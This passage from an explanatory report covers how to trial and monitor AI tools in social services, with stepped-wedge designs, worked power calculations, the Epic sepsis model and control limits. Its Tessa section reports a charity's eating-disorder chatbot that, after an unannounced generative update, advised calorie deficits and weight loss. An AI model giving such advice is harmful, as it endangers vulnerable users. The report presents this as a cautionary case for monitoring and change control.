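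When researchers randomize clusters with m cases each, they need more cases than an individually randomized trial by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 cases per office and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so a trial with 1,200 cases in 12 offices provides about as much information as 202 independent cases.

Adding cases to the same offices helps very little, because the 12 offices could never provide more information than 12/0.05 = 240 independent cases, however many clients they saw. Spreading the same 1,200 cases over 24 offices would help much more, reducing the design effect to 3.45. An agency that wants a better trial should therefore usually recruit more offices before extending it.

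### How a stepped wedge works

In an ordinary, or parallel, cluster trial, half the offices get the tool and the others do not. In a *stepped-wedge trial*, all offices start without the tool and switch to it in random order. The diagram shows 12 offices over five periods, with ○ for periods without the tool and ● for periods with it.

| Offices | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
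|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 4–6 | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● |
| 7–9 | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● |
| 10–12 | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● |

Researchers can compare offices with and without the tool in the same period, such as the six that have it and the six that do not in period 3. They can also compare each office before and after it switches, so that it serves as its own control. Offices do not switch back, so workers cannot carry what they learn from the tool into their control cases. *Novel Web-Based Technology to Promote Goal-Setting in Complex Chronic Illness*, a trial of a tool for the families of chronically ill children, used the design partly for this reason.

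Cases with the tool come later on average than cases without it. In the diagram, the average period is 4 for cases with the tool and 2 for cases without it. If outcomes were already improving by two points each period, a simple comparison would make a useless tool appear to improve them by four points, the same error as in a before-and-after comparison.

The standard analysis, which the statisticians Michael Hussey and James Hughes published in 2007, deals with this by modelling calendar time:

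Y_ijk = μ + α_i + β_j + θX_ij + e_ijk

Y_ijk is the outcome of client k at office i in period j, and μ is the overall level. The site effect α_i allows some offices to do better than others throughout, while the period effect β_j allows all offices to do better or worse in a particular period. X_ij is 1 if office i has the tool in period j and 0 if not, so θ is the treatment effect. The remaining variation between clients is e_ijk. If the tool were useless, the period effects would account for the steady improvement and θ would be 0.

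### A comparison with 12 offices

Suppose an agency has 1,200 cases in 12 offices and wants 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level, and ρ is 0.05. The smallest detectable effect is then 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). The table gives this effect in standard deviations, and in percentage points for an outcome, such as becoming homeless again, that normally affects 20 percent of clients.

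| Design | Standard deviations | Percentage points, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Individual randomization | 0.16 | 6 |
| Stepped wedge, five periods | 0.27 | 11 |
| Parallel cluster trial | 0.39 | 16 |

For individual randomization with 600 cases per group, the calculation is 2.8 × √(4/1,200) = 0.16. For the parallel cluster trial, this is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, which gives 0.162 × √5.95 = 0.39.

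The stepped wedge needs Hussey and Hughes's formula for the variance of the estimated effect:

variance = Is(s + Tτ) / [(IU − W)s + (U² + ITU − TW − IV)τ]

The trial has I = 12 offices, T = 5 periods and 20 cases per office in each period. The variance between offices is τ = 0.05, and differences between clients add a variance of s = 0.95/20 = 0.0475 to each office's average in a period. U = 30 is the number of filled circles in the diagram, counting each office separately. W = 270 is the number of offices with the tool in each period, squared and then summed over periods (0² + 3² + 6² + 9² + 12²). V = 90 is the number of periods each office has the tool, squared and then summed over offices. The variance of the estimated effect is 0.0095 and its standard error is 0.098, so the smallest detectable effect is 0.27.

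The stepped wedge can detect a smaller effect than the parallel cluster trial here because it compares each office with itself, which removes lasting differences between offices. This advantage disappears when those differences are small. For example, at ρ = 0.01, the parallel trial could detect an effect of 0.23 and the stepped wedge 0.25. All the figures for cluster designs are also slightly too low, because they use a normal distribution that fits poorly with so few clusters. A standard correction for 12 offices raises the parallel trial's figure from 0.39 to about 0.44.

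Randomizing clients becomes the less powerful choice only when contamination is severe. In this example, an individually randomized trial would be more likely than the stepped wedge to detect a benefit unless more than about 40 percent of that benefit spilled over to the control group. But spillover would make the trial underestimate the benefit, which could mislead an agency weighing the tool's cost.

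None of these trials could reliably detect a small effect. The estimated reduction in harm in the Colorado trial was 0.05 standard deviations, less than a third of the smallest effect that even the individually randomized version could reliably detect.

### The English children's social care trials

Three stepped-wedge trials in English children's services, which tested ways of organising social work rather than AI, show how the design works in practice. In the Family Safeguarding model, social workers share a team with specialists in domestic abuse, mental health and addiction, and staff learn a counselling method called motivational interviewing. The aim is to help parents so that more children can safely stay at home.

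In Cambridgeshire, the number of children on child protection plans in Family Safeguarding teams fell from 519 in 2019 to 239 in 2020, as Faulkner-Ellis, Amaral and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the Impact of Family Safeguarding on Children's Social Care Outcomes*. These early results came from an evaluation with no comparison group, and 2020 was the first year of the Covid pandemic, so Family Safeguarding may not have caused the fall.

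*Strengthening Families, Protecting Children* (Schoenwald, Collyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a planned trial in five local authorities: Walsall, Lancashire, Telford and Wrekin, Wandsworth, and Swindon. A different authority would start the intervention every six months. The main outcome was whether a child entered care within 18 months of a first referral, which happened to about 6 percent of children. The researchers expected data on 51,000 children and calculated that they could detect a change of 1.05 percentage points, about a sixth of the usual rate.

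The estimated ρ was only 0.00722, but each authority would contribute about 10,200 children. In a parallel trial, the design effect would have been about 75, and the 51,000 children would have provided about as much information as 680 independent ones. The stepped wedge is much more precise because it compares each authority with itself, but it relies on the statistical model to separate the effect of the new teams from other changes over those years.

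The order was also only partly random. Two authorities were ready to start early and three needed more time, so the researchers randomized the order within each group. That left 2 × 6 = 12 possible orders instead of 120. The plan includes a permutation test, which compares the actual result with the results that other orders would have given and does not depend on the model being right. With 12 equally likely orders, the smallest p-value such a test can produce is 1/12, or 0.083, so even a very large effect could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

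The 18-month outcome period is long compared with the six-month steps. A child referred five months before an authority switches counts as a control, even if the family then works with the new team for a year. Schoenwald and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the model look less effective than it is, and planned further analyses that group children by how long they spent under the new model.

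The rollout began in autumn 2020, during the pandemic. The researchers have since added a difference-in-differences analysis to deal with the disruption, according to *Family Safeguarding Model*, a page from Foundations, the research centre that runs the trial. They expect to finish by March 2028 and have not published results.

The related trials have also had trouble. *No Wrong Door* gives teenagers in care or close to entering it a key worker and a team of specialists. Leicester, one of the five authorities in its trial, withdrew before the start. Foundations' *No Wrong Door Model* also gives March 2028 as the completion date. *Family Valued* trains staff to make decisions with families. Machuel, Ratajczak and colleagues (2020) explain in a plan revised in May 2026 that two of its five authorities could not introduce the model on time. Foundations cancelled the randomized trial and will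 instead compare the other three authorities with up to 139 elsewhere in England, in what it now calls a pilot.

A larger non-randomized study of Family Safeguarding may report first. Faulkner-Ellis and colleagues plan to compare 14 authorities that adopted the model with 128 that did not, and to deliver their final report in March 2027. They exclude two authorities that dropped the model, Luton after two years and Cambridgeshire after five. Their estimate will therefore cover only places that kept the model, and may be more favourable than a council considering it should expect.

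### A trial of an AI note-taker

Stepped-wedge trials of AI are more advanced in health care. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes one at UW Health in Wisconsin. The tool listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, much as Magic Notes does for social workers. The researchers randomly divided 66 doctors and other practitioners into three waves, which got the tool at different times over 24 weeks. Each cluster was a single practitioner, surveyed repeatedly.

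Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day. Work exhaustion also fell, while the gain in professional fulfilment was modest and not significant. The raw fulfilment figures look more impressive, with the share of practitioners who had a high score rising from 26 to 42 percent. An agency running an ordinary before-and-after pilot would probably have published that increase.

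The result on documentation time is good evidence for such tools, because it comes from software logs and barely changed when the researchers removed a few extreme values. A reduction in work outside normal hours was no longer statistically significant in a similar check. The effect on exhaustion is harder to judge, because participants had volunteered to use the tool and knew when they had it.

By chance, the last wave began the trial less fulfilled and more burnt out than the first. Comparing waves that had the tool with waves still waiting for it would therefore have made the tool look better than it was. The analysis reduced this problem by allowing each practitioner a different starting level.

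Nobody seems to have published a stepped-wedge trial of an AI tool in social services, although an agency may have run one without publicizing it. The closest may be *Improving In-person Interpreter Utilization in Complex Care*, a hospital study by Barwise, Strechen and colleagues. It used an algorithm to get interpreters to more of the seriously ill patients who preferred a language other than English. Agencies could copy the Wisconsin trial fairly easily. Swindon's pilot of Magic Notes involved 20 staff, and if the council had randomized their starting dates, the pilot would have been a small stepped-wedge trial at almost no extra cost.

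### The dispute over the design

Defenders of the stepped wedge value it because every site eventually gets the intervention, which makes managers more willing to take part. Agencies often have to introduce a tool in stages anyway because they have few trainers. Schoenwald and colleagues argue that the Family Safeguarding rollout had to be staggered, so randomizing its order denied nobody a service they would otherwise have had. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the plan for a trial in Brazilian cities, adds that comparisons both within and between sites increase statistical power.

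American child welfare agencies often do not meet the conditions for the design. Pergamit, Courtney and Lery (2026), in *From Evidence to Impact*, praise randomized rollouts for measuring effects on a whole system, but report that agencies usually lack outcome data from before the change. Some agencies also insist on starting with the areas in greatest need or with their best offices. The order is then not random, and early sites differ from late ones in ways that can affect the outcome.

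Critics object that the stepped-wedge design commits every site to an unproven tool. In the example with 12 offices, the stepped wedge and the parallel trial would each expose 600 clients to it. But the stepped wedge would end with all 12 offices using the tool before anyone had analysed the full results, while six offices in the parallel trial would never have adopted it. Staff who were using the tool might find it hard to give up.

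The agency can avoid much of this exposure with little loss of statistical power by ending the trial after period 4, before the last three offices switch. The smallest detectable effect would rise only from 0.27 to 0.29. A parallel trial could match that figure if all 12 offices collected data for two periods without the tool and half of them then used it for three. Much of the stepped wedge's apparent advantage over a parallel trial therefore comes from having data on each office before the switch, which a parallel trial can also collect.

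Another objection to stepped-wedge trials is confounding with time. The model's period effects are the same for every office, so they cannot account for a rent rise that affects only some towns or a pandemic that disrupts one council more than another. A parallel trial has the same local shocks, but both groups run at the same time throughout, so its estimate depends less on modelling time correctly.

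The model can also give badly wrong estimates if a tool's effect changes with experience. Hussey and Hughes's basic version assumes that the full effect appears at once and stays constant. Suppose a tool has no effect in an office's first period of use, while staff learn it, and then raises the share of clients who stay housed by 4, 8 and 12 percentage points in the next three periods. The average gain over all the cases with the tool in the 12-office trial is 4 points, but this version would estimate a loss of about one point.

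This happens because the model partly compares offices that have just switched with offices that have had the tool for a while. As the experienced offices keep improving, the new ones look worse. Machuel and colleagues abandoned a similar model for this reason and chose a method that compares authorities using Family Valued only with authorities not using it. Researchers can also estimate a separate effect for each length of use, as Afshar and Baumann did in an exploratory analysis. They found little sign that the effect changed over time, but 24 weeks is a short period, and such estimates need more data.

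These objections do not rule out the stepped wedge. If an agency has already decided to introduce a tool everywhere in stages, randomizing the order is much better than choosing it, and the main alternative is a before-and-after comparison. If the agency is still deciding whether to adopt the tool, a parallel trial with a good baseline period has nearly the same power, relies on fewer assumptions and leaves half the offices unchanged. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a parallel trial of AI note-taking tools with 238 physicians in three groups, so the design is feasible for such tools.

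### When the tool changes during the trial

A vendor can update an AI system between one step of a trial and the next, whereas a drug keeps the same formula throughout. Afshar and Baumann warn that an AI note-taker may work differently in week 15 than in week 2, and that the hospital may get no notice of the change. In a stepped wedge, the offices that switch last may use only the new version.

Researchers can record the version used in each case and estimate a separate effect for each version. This works only while some offices still lack the tool. If the vendor updated the tool at the start of period 4 in the 12-office trial, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.31 standard deviations for the old version and 0.45 for the new one. If the update came at the start of period 5, when every office would have the tool, researchers could not separate the new version's effect from anything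 else that happened in that period.

An agency can instead require the vendor to keep the version fixed. Agweyu and colleagues specified version 2.0 of their tool, running the May 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o with fixed settings. A fixed version makes the result easier to interpret, but the model was old by the time the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. They describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment, since newer models are likely to do better. Freezing a version may also be unacceptable if an update fixes a security fault or a dangerous error.

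If the vendor will not freeze the tool, researchers can look for unannounced changes. The Wisconsin team used difference-in-differences to check daily data on documentation and use over rolling two-week windows, and investigated any significant shift. This check could miss a change that affects accuracy but not working time. Running the same stored cases through the tool every week would be more likely to reveal such a change, though its output may vary a little between runs even without an update.

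A long trial might also define the intervention as a subscription to the tool, including any updates the vendor makes. This is reasonable for an agency deciding whether to renew a contract, but the result would average over several versions and provide little evidence about any particular alignment method.

To test a method, the agency could randomize when each office receives it. Suppose all 12 offices already use a housing matcher and the vendor has developed a fairness constraint for it. The agency could switch on the constraint at different offices in random order and leave the rest of the software unchanged. The offices still waiting would serve as the ablation arm, and θ would be the effect of the constraint alone. The vendor would have to support two versions during the trial, and with 1,200 cases the agency could still detect only effects of about 0.27 standard deviations or larger.

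## Monitoring after deployment

Even a good trial tests only certain versions of a tool, on a limited group of clients, usually for a year or two. An agency that adopts the tool may use it for much longer, on more people and in different conditions. *Post-deployment monitoring* is the planned collection of data on performance and harm while the agency uses the tool.

Some harms are too rare to appear reliably in a trial. If a tool causes a serious mistake in one case in 10,000, a trial with 5,000 cases in the tool group has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one. A large agency with 50,000 cases a year would have about five. Clients also change over time. After a factory closes, for example, many families with no history with the service may ask for help, and a model that relies on past contact will give them low scores.

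Workers get used to a tool. In the western US county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the score's effects faded even though recorded use rose. A social worker who has approved 300 good drafts may read the next one less carefully. Vendors also keep updating their products.

A tool can change the data an agency uses to judge it. If a risk score directs help to the right families and the help works, fewer of those families come to harm, so the score looks less accurate. An agency that tracks only accuracy could wrongly conclude that the tool has gotten worse.

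### What health regulators require

US drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning about them. Medical device manufacturers usually have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have contributed to. The FDA can also require a company to study a high-risk device after approval, and can order extra surveillance of some devices already on sale.

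Such reports depend on somebody noticing a harm and connecting it to the product. That is easy when a patient collapses after an injection, but much harder when software marks a scan as normal and the patient learns of a tumour two years later. Social services have the same difficulty, because a family that a model wrongly ranks as low risk doesn't get a visit.

A manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared medical device normally needs a new clearance, but since 2022 US law has allowed an exception for changes covered by a *predetermined change control plan*. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what results would be good enough, and what risks the changes carry. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its tumour-detection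 software on scans from new hospitals, as long as the software still finds at least 90 percent of tumours, but not extend it to a different disease. *How to Measure Performance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, by the law firm Knobbe Martens, mentions that the FDA has issued guidance on such plans for AI devices.

The FDA is still working out how to monitor AI medical devices in use. In September 2025 it asked for practical ways to measure their real-world performance and detect changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The American Hospital Association replied that oversight should focus on higher-risk devices and pointed to hospitals' limited resources, 24x7 Magazine reports.

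In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own product. A council whose note-taking tool runs on another company's language model may likewise need to monitor both. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA paper poses 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

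In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime. It hopes to finish the guidance by autumn 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). It has also hired ECRI, a patient safety organization, to build a national system for tracking AI devices in hospitals. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 authorized devices are available and no central mechanism tracks how they perform after deployment. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027 and analyse 12 months of data, so results will not be public soon.

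Social services in England and the United States appear to have no national system for reporting harm from AI tools. When the EU's rules for high-risk AI take effect in December 2027, developers of benefit systems will have to monitor those systems in use and report serious incidents to national authorities.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which supplies patient record software to many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, but researchers at the University of Michigan did not publish their findings until 2021. They reported that the model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases and generated alerts for 18 percent of patients, the figures that Liu and colleagues cite. Staff who receive so many alerts can learn to ignore them, including the correct ones.

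Performance also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The poor results are probably partly due to the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so some of the model's warnings would have come too late to be useful.

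Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The hospitals used the new version for alerts but kept calculating the old version's scores in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new version performed better at all four systems, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

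The new version still raised many false alarms. At a cut-off that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. That cut-off was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many patients or get far too many alerts. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a basic blood test, because the new version gives no usable score that early. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the new version caught about 42 percent of cases there, although a prediction could hardly have helped patients who already had sepsis.

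Although the study did not measure whether patients did better, it is strong evidence that the new version is more accurate. Even so, more than 100 organizations were still using the original in August 2025, seven years after its release. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce such tools without checking them on their own patients.

### Tessa

Unlike most AI in social services, the chatbot Tessa had a favourable result from a randomized trial. Psychologists had turned an established online programme for preventing eating disorders into an introduction and eight scripted conversations. Tessa was *rule-based*, so it could send only replies that people had written in advance.

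Scripted replies could still do harm. The chatbot Tessa asked one woman when she had felt best about her body. She answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones, and the standard reply praised her for recognizing a moment of confidence. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how seven reviewers found such problems by reading transcripts every month. Over six months, they reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users in no more than 60 hours in total. They replaced much of the praise with neutral wording and found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 comments.

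The trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use the chatbot Tessa or join a waiting list, and followed them for six months.

| Outcome | Result with Tessa |
|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | 0.20 standard deviations lower at three months (p = 0.03) and 0.19 lower at six (p = 0.04) |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms | 0.29 standard deviations lower at three months (p = 0.003), no significant difference at six |
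| Belief in a thin ideal, depression, anxiety | No significant difference |
| Odds of staying free of an eating disorder | 2.4 times as high at three months (95 percent interval 1.4 to 4.1) and 2.1 times at six (1.3 to 3.6) |

These are modest but useful gains for a cheap programme. The Hospitalist (2022) reported that Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, called the design "very preliminary" because comparing Tessa with a waiting list cannot show whether it works better than other kinds of help. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity that had helped fund the work, agreed to put Tessa on its website within weeks. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who led the trial, called this "the fastest research-to-practice translation I've ever seen". NEDA planned to offer Tessa both to people at risk of an eating disorder and to people who already seemed to have one, a wider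 group than the trial had studied.

Later in 2022, Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said the charity had not been told about the change and would not have approved it.

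In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders charity complained that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. The text was removed. Rauws said it was part of the original script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If she was right, Tessa's content already differed from what the trial had tested. Rauws said that NEDA reported another bad answer in early 2023, which came from the generative feature, and that Cass dealt with it immediately. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant.

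In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, asked Tessa, the chatbot of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa advised her to eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, maintain a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories and lose one or two pounds a week. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots. Gizmodo reported that about 2,500 people had used the chatbot and that outsiders could not tell how many had received harmful advice.

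*National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports NEDA's statement that the "current version" of Tessa might have given harmful information. The trial was still good evidence about the scripted version, but it provided no evidence about generated answers because no woman in the trial had received one. An agency should therefore record which version each piece of evidence covers, and its contract should require the vendor to announce changes and let the agency refuse them. A change control plan for Tessa could have allowed edits to the scripts but required NEDA's approval for any feature that generated replies.

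Maxwell's complaint also came while NEDA was closing its telephone helpline. Thompson later said the closure was a separate decision, but it left people who lost access to Tessa unable to turn to the helpline instead. An agency that might have to switch off a tool at short notice needs to keep another way of providing the service.

### A monitoring plan for an agency

A social-service agency could run the plan below without waiting for a regulator. The thresholds are examples, and each agency would have to set its own before the tool goes live, because staff who have invested in a tool may be tempted to explain away a bad result if they choose the threshold afterwards.

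| What the agency does | What it can detect | Example of a rule set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a fixed number of random cases each month | Errors that nobody complained about | Investigate if serious errors exceed the control limit |
| Logs each override and the reason for it | Workers who have stopped checking the tool or stopped trusting it | Interview staff and test them with planted errors if overrides fall by half |
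| Links complaints and appeals to the tool's output and version | Errors that clients notice | Check all similar cases when an appeal succeeds because the output was wrong |
| Compares results by group | Unequal errors or benefits | Suspend the affected use if a larger sample confirms the gap |
| Keeps a small random group without the tool | Loss of the original benefit | Stop using the tool if a year's results rule out a worthwhile gain |

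The sample of cases has to be random because reviewers who choose their own cases tend to choose the interesting ones. For a risk score, the sample should include families the agency decided not to visit, since these include the families whose danger the score missed.

Override rates are hard to interpret alone. A falling rate may mean that the tool has improved or that workers have stopped reading its output. Tracking how long workers spend checking helps to distinguish between these explanations. If social workers used to take eight minutes to approve a draft and now take one, the agency should suspect that they are checking less, even if the drafts are better.

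Complaints can reveal kinds of error that nobody expected, but they cannot show how common an error is, because many clients do not know that software influenced their case and people in crisis may not have the energy to appeal. Both complaints about Tessa before May 2023 led to a quick fix of the answer in question. A better rule would have been to check which version was running and read a sample of other conversations.

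An agency that keeps a small, random group of cases without the tool can continue to estimate what would happen if it switched the tool off. The group also gives developers outcomes that the tool has not influenced, which they need for retraining. But a small group can reveal only large differences. Suppose an agency handles 10,000 cases a year, keeps 5 percent of them without the tool, and normally sees bad outcomes for 20 percent of clients. With a year of data, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about five percentage points. If workers would apply what they learned from the tool to the cases without it, the agency has to withhold the tool from whole teams, which makes differences even harder to detect. Withholding a tool is easy to defend while its benefit is uncertain. If a strong trial has shown that the tool prevents serious harm, the agency should shrink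 the group or eliminate it.

Some failures are serious enough that a tool should go offline immediately after a single confirmed case and stay offline until somebody knows the cause. Examples include a benefits assistant advising a claimant to hide income and a chatbot encouraging self-harm. The plan should name the person who can take the tool offline outside working hours.

### A control limit for errors in case notes

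Monthly error rates go up and down by chance, and an agency that investigates every rise will soon stop investigating any. A *control limit* is a threshold that the rate would rarely cross if nothing had changed. Factories have used such limits for about a century. A common formula is:

upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the usual error rate and n is the number of cases in the sample. Suppose a council uses an AI tool to draft case notes. Reviewers compare a random sample with the recordings during the first few months and find a serious error, such as an invented statement, in 4 percent of the approved notes. The council then reviews 200 notes a month:

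upper limit = 0.04 + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 200) = 0.04 + 0.042 = 0.082

The limit is 8.2 percent, or 16.3 notes, so 17 or more notes with serious errors in a month would trigger an investigation. If the true rate stays at 4 percent, this will happen in about 0.3 percent of months, or once in 27 years. If an update doubles the true rate to 8 percent, the chance of crossing the limit is about 43 percent in the first month and 82 percent within three months.

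The monthly limit often misses smaller changes. If the true rate rose from 4 to 6 percent, the monthly rate would exceed the limit in only about one month in ten. Pooling six months gives a sample of 1,200 notes and a limit of 5.7 percent. With a true rate of 6 percent, the pooled rate would exceed that limit about two times in three. The council could use the monthly limit to detect sudden failures and the six-month limit to detect slow decline.

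If each check takes half an hour, 200 notes take 100 hours a month. Checking only 50 would save 75 hours but raise the limit to 12.3 percent, so the error rate could more than double and often go unnoticed. The limit is also high for small groups of clients. If a tenth of the notes concern disabled children, the monthly sample contains about 20 such notes, with a limit of 17 percent. A year's samples would contain about 240, with a limit of 7.8 percent.

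A control limit only shows whether performance has changed. A steady 4 percent of notes with invented statements may still be too many. Reviewers' standards can also drift, so the council should occasionally add previously reviewed notes to the sample, without telling reviewers, and check whether they judge them as before.

### When an updated model needs a new trial

Repeating a trial for every update would be impractical. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) works out what an existing trial can establish about a version of the tool that was not tested. Its examples are medical alerts, but the method suits any tool that gives one of a few fixed outputs.

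They look for cases where the new version gives the same output as a version in the trial. For those cases, the trial provides evidence about how people fare. Where no version in the trial gave that output for similar people, Chen and Oberst assume the worst possible result to get a lower bound on the new version's average outcome, and the best possible result to get an upper bound. This relies on four assumptions:

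- A version affects people only through its output in their case and its overall performance, which influences how far workers trust it.
- For the same output, better performance never makes the result worse: Y(a, m₁) ≤ Y(a, m₂) whenever m₁ < m₂, where a is the output and m is performance.
- Some output, such as "no alert", is neutral, so workers who see it act as they would without the tool.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

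In an invented example, a housing agency ran a trial of a tool that alerts caseworkers when a family may lose its home. The tool raised alerts for the 20 percent of families at greatest risk.

| Families | Share of all families | Still housed without an alert | Still housed with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 10% | 50% | 65% |
| High risk | 10% | 70% | 75% |
| Medium risk | 10% | 80% | Unknown |
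| Low risk | 70% | 90% | Unknown |

Overall, 83 percent of families stayed housed without the tool and 85 percent with it. The vendor now offers an update that predicts more accurately and raises alerts only for families at very high risk. By assumption, those families do at least as well as they did with the old alerts, and the trial shows how the others do without one:

lower bound = 0.1 × 65 + 0.1 × 70 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.7 × 90 = 84.5 percent

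The upper bound is 88 percent, which is possible only if every family at very high risk stays housed. The update is therefore better than no tool, but the agency cannot tell whether it is better than the old version. These bounds ignore sampling error, for which Chen and Oberst provide a confidence interval.

Suppose instead that the more accurate update also raises alerts for families at medium risk. Nobody knows how these families respond to alerts, because none received one in the trial. The bounds are now 77 and 93 percent, so the update could be worse than having no tool. If the agency assumes that an alert never makes a family worse off, the lower bound rises to 85 percent. Otherwise it needs new trial data, at least for families at medium risk. The agency would also have no useful lower bound for an update that performs worse than the trial version, because workers might trust its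 alerts less.

Chen and Oberst recommend including at least two models of differing performance in the original trial. The trial then covers more outputs and can test some of the assumptions. If people do worse with the better model even where both models give the same output, the assumption about performance is false. If results differ where both models are silent, silence is not neutral. Passing these tests does not prove that the assumptions hold for later versions.

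They also warn against accepting an update just because it is more accurate. In their simulation of a medical alert, 48 percent of patients survived with a model that was 62.5 percent accurate, while 71 percent survived with one that was only 47.5 percent accurate. The more accurate model flagged the most obvious cases, where an alert barely helped. The numbers are invented, but the same problem could arise in social services, where caseworkers may already be watching the families with the highest scores.

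The assumptions will often fail in social services. The absence of an alert is not always neutral, because a caseworker may take it as reassurance and look less closely. A child protection score from 1 to 20 has no silent output. A single measure of performance can hide a decline for a particular group, and the calculation applies only to people like those in the trial. For a language model that writes free text, almost no outputs will match one from the trial, so the bounds will usually be too wide to help. This would have applied to Tessa's generated answers.

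An agency can sort updates by how much new evidence they need. If a new version gives the same outputs on a large set of stored cases, the agency has little reason to repeat the trial. If an update changes who gets an alert, the original trial may be enough to estimate how large the effect could be. A new kind of output, a new purpose or a new group of clients requires new evidence. The agency could get it by giving the update to randomly chosen teams first, while the others keep the old version.

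### What agencies can manage

The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) indicates English councils' capacity for this work. The association surveyed 151 authorities in November and December 2025, and 110 replied. In children's services, 79 percent used AI, and just over half of those used Magic Notes. Only 4 percent had an AI strategy specific to children's services, and another 38 percent had one for the whole authority, but 74 percent had guidance for staff.

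The median authority had 10.3 full-time data posts supporting children's services. Nearly all authorities had staff who used Excel, which is enough to draw a random sample and compare a monthly count with a control limit. But only a third had staff who used statistical analysis such as significance tests, and about half of those said the staff were well trained in it. So about one authority in six had the skills to analyse a randomized group properly. The true figure may be lower, because authorities that did not reply were more likely to have a "requires improvement" rating from the schools and children's services inspectorate.

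Linking complaints to a tool's output may be harder than the statistics. A lack of unique identifiers hindered data sharing between services in 54 percent of authorities, and 18 percent described their ability to configure their case management system as weak. A council in that position may need the vendor to record which version of a tool produced a note. Staff also use tools that their employer did not buy for the purpose, and an agency cannot monitor use it does not know about. In a national survey in the United States, nearly two-thirds of social workers used AI in their jobs, according to *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits* (Lloyd, 2026).

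Councils could share the work of reviewing notes. The association and the Department for Education are designing a national centre of excellence for data in children's services, and the department has paid for meetings where councils compare their experience with AI, as described in Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026). About 46 of the councils in the survey used Magic Notes. If each reviewed 20 random notes a month by the same rules, which would take each council about ten hours, they would have 920 notes in total. With a usual error rate of 4 percent, the control limit would be 5.9 percent, far tighter than any council could manage alone. The pooled rate could still hide a serious problem in a single council, so each would also need to follow up its own bad cases.

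## What a single field pilot can and cannot show

An agency usually has to decide whether to use a tool long before it has any monitoring data, and often its only field evidence is one pilot. Suppose an office that advises people with housing problems gives its 12 workers an AI assistant for three months. The vendor fine-tuned the assistant, a language model, on advice corrected by experienced housing officers, so that it would follow housing law and help people keep their current home where possible. The workers use it in 600 cases, 50 each. They like it, it rarely breaks down, and nobody sees any seriously harmful advice, such as telling tenants to move out before they legally have to. A regional service that handles 100,000 cases a year now wants to know what the pilot proves.

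### What pilots are for

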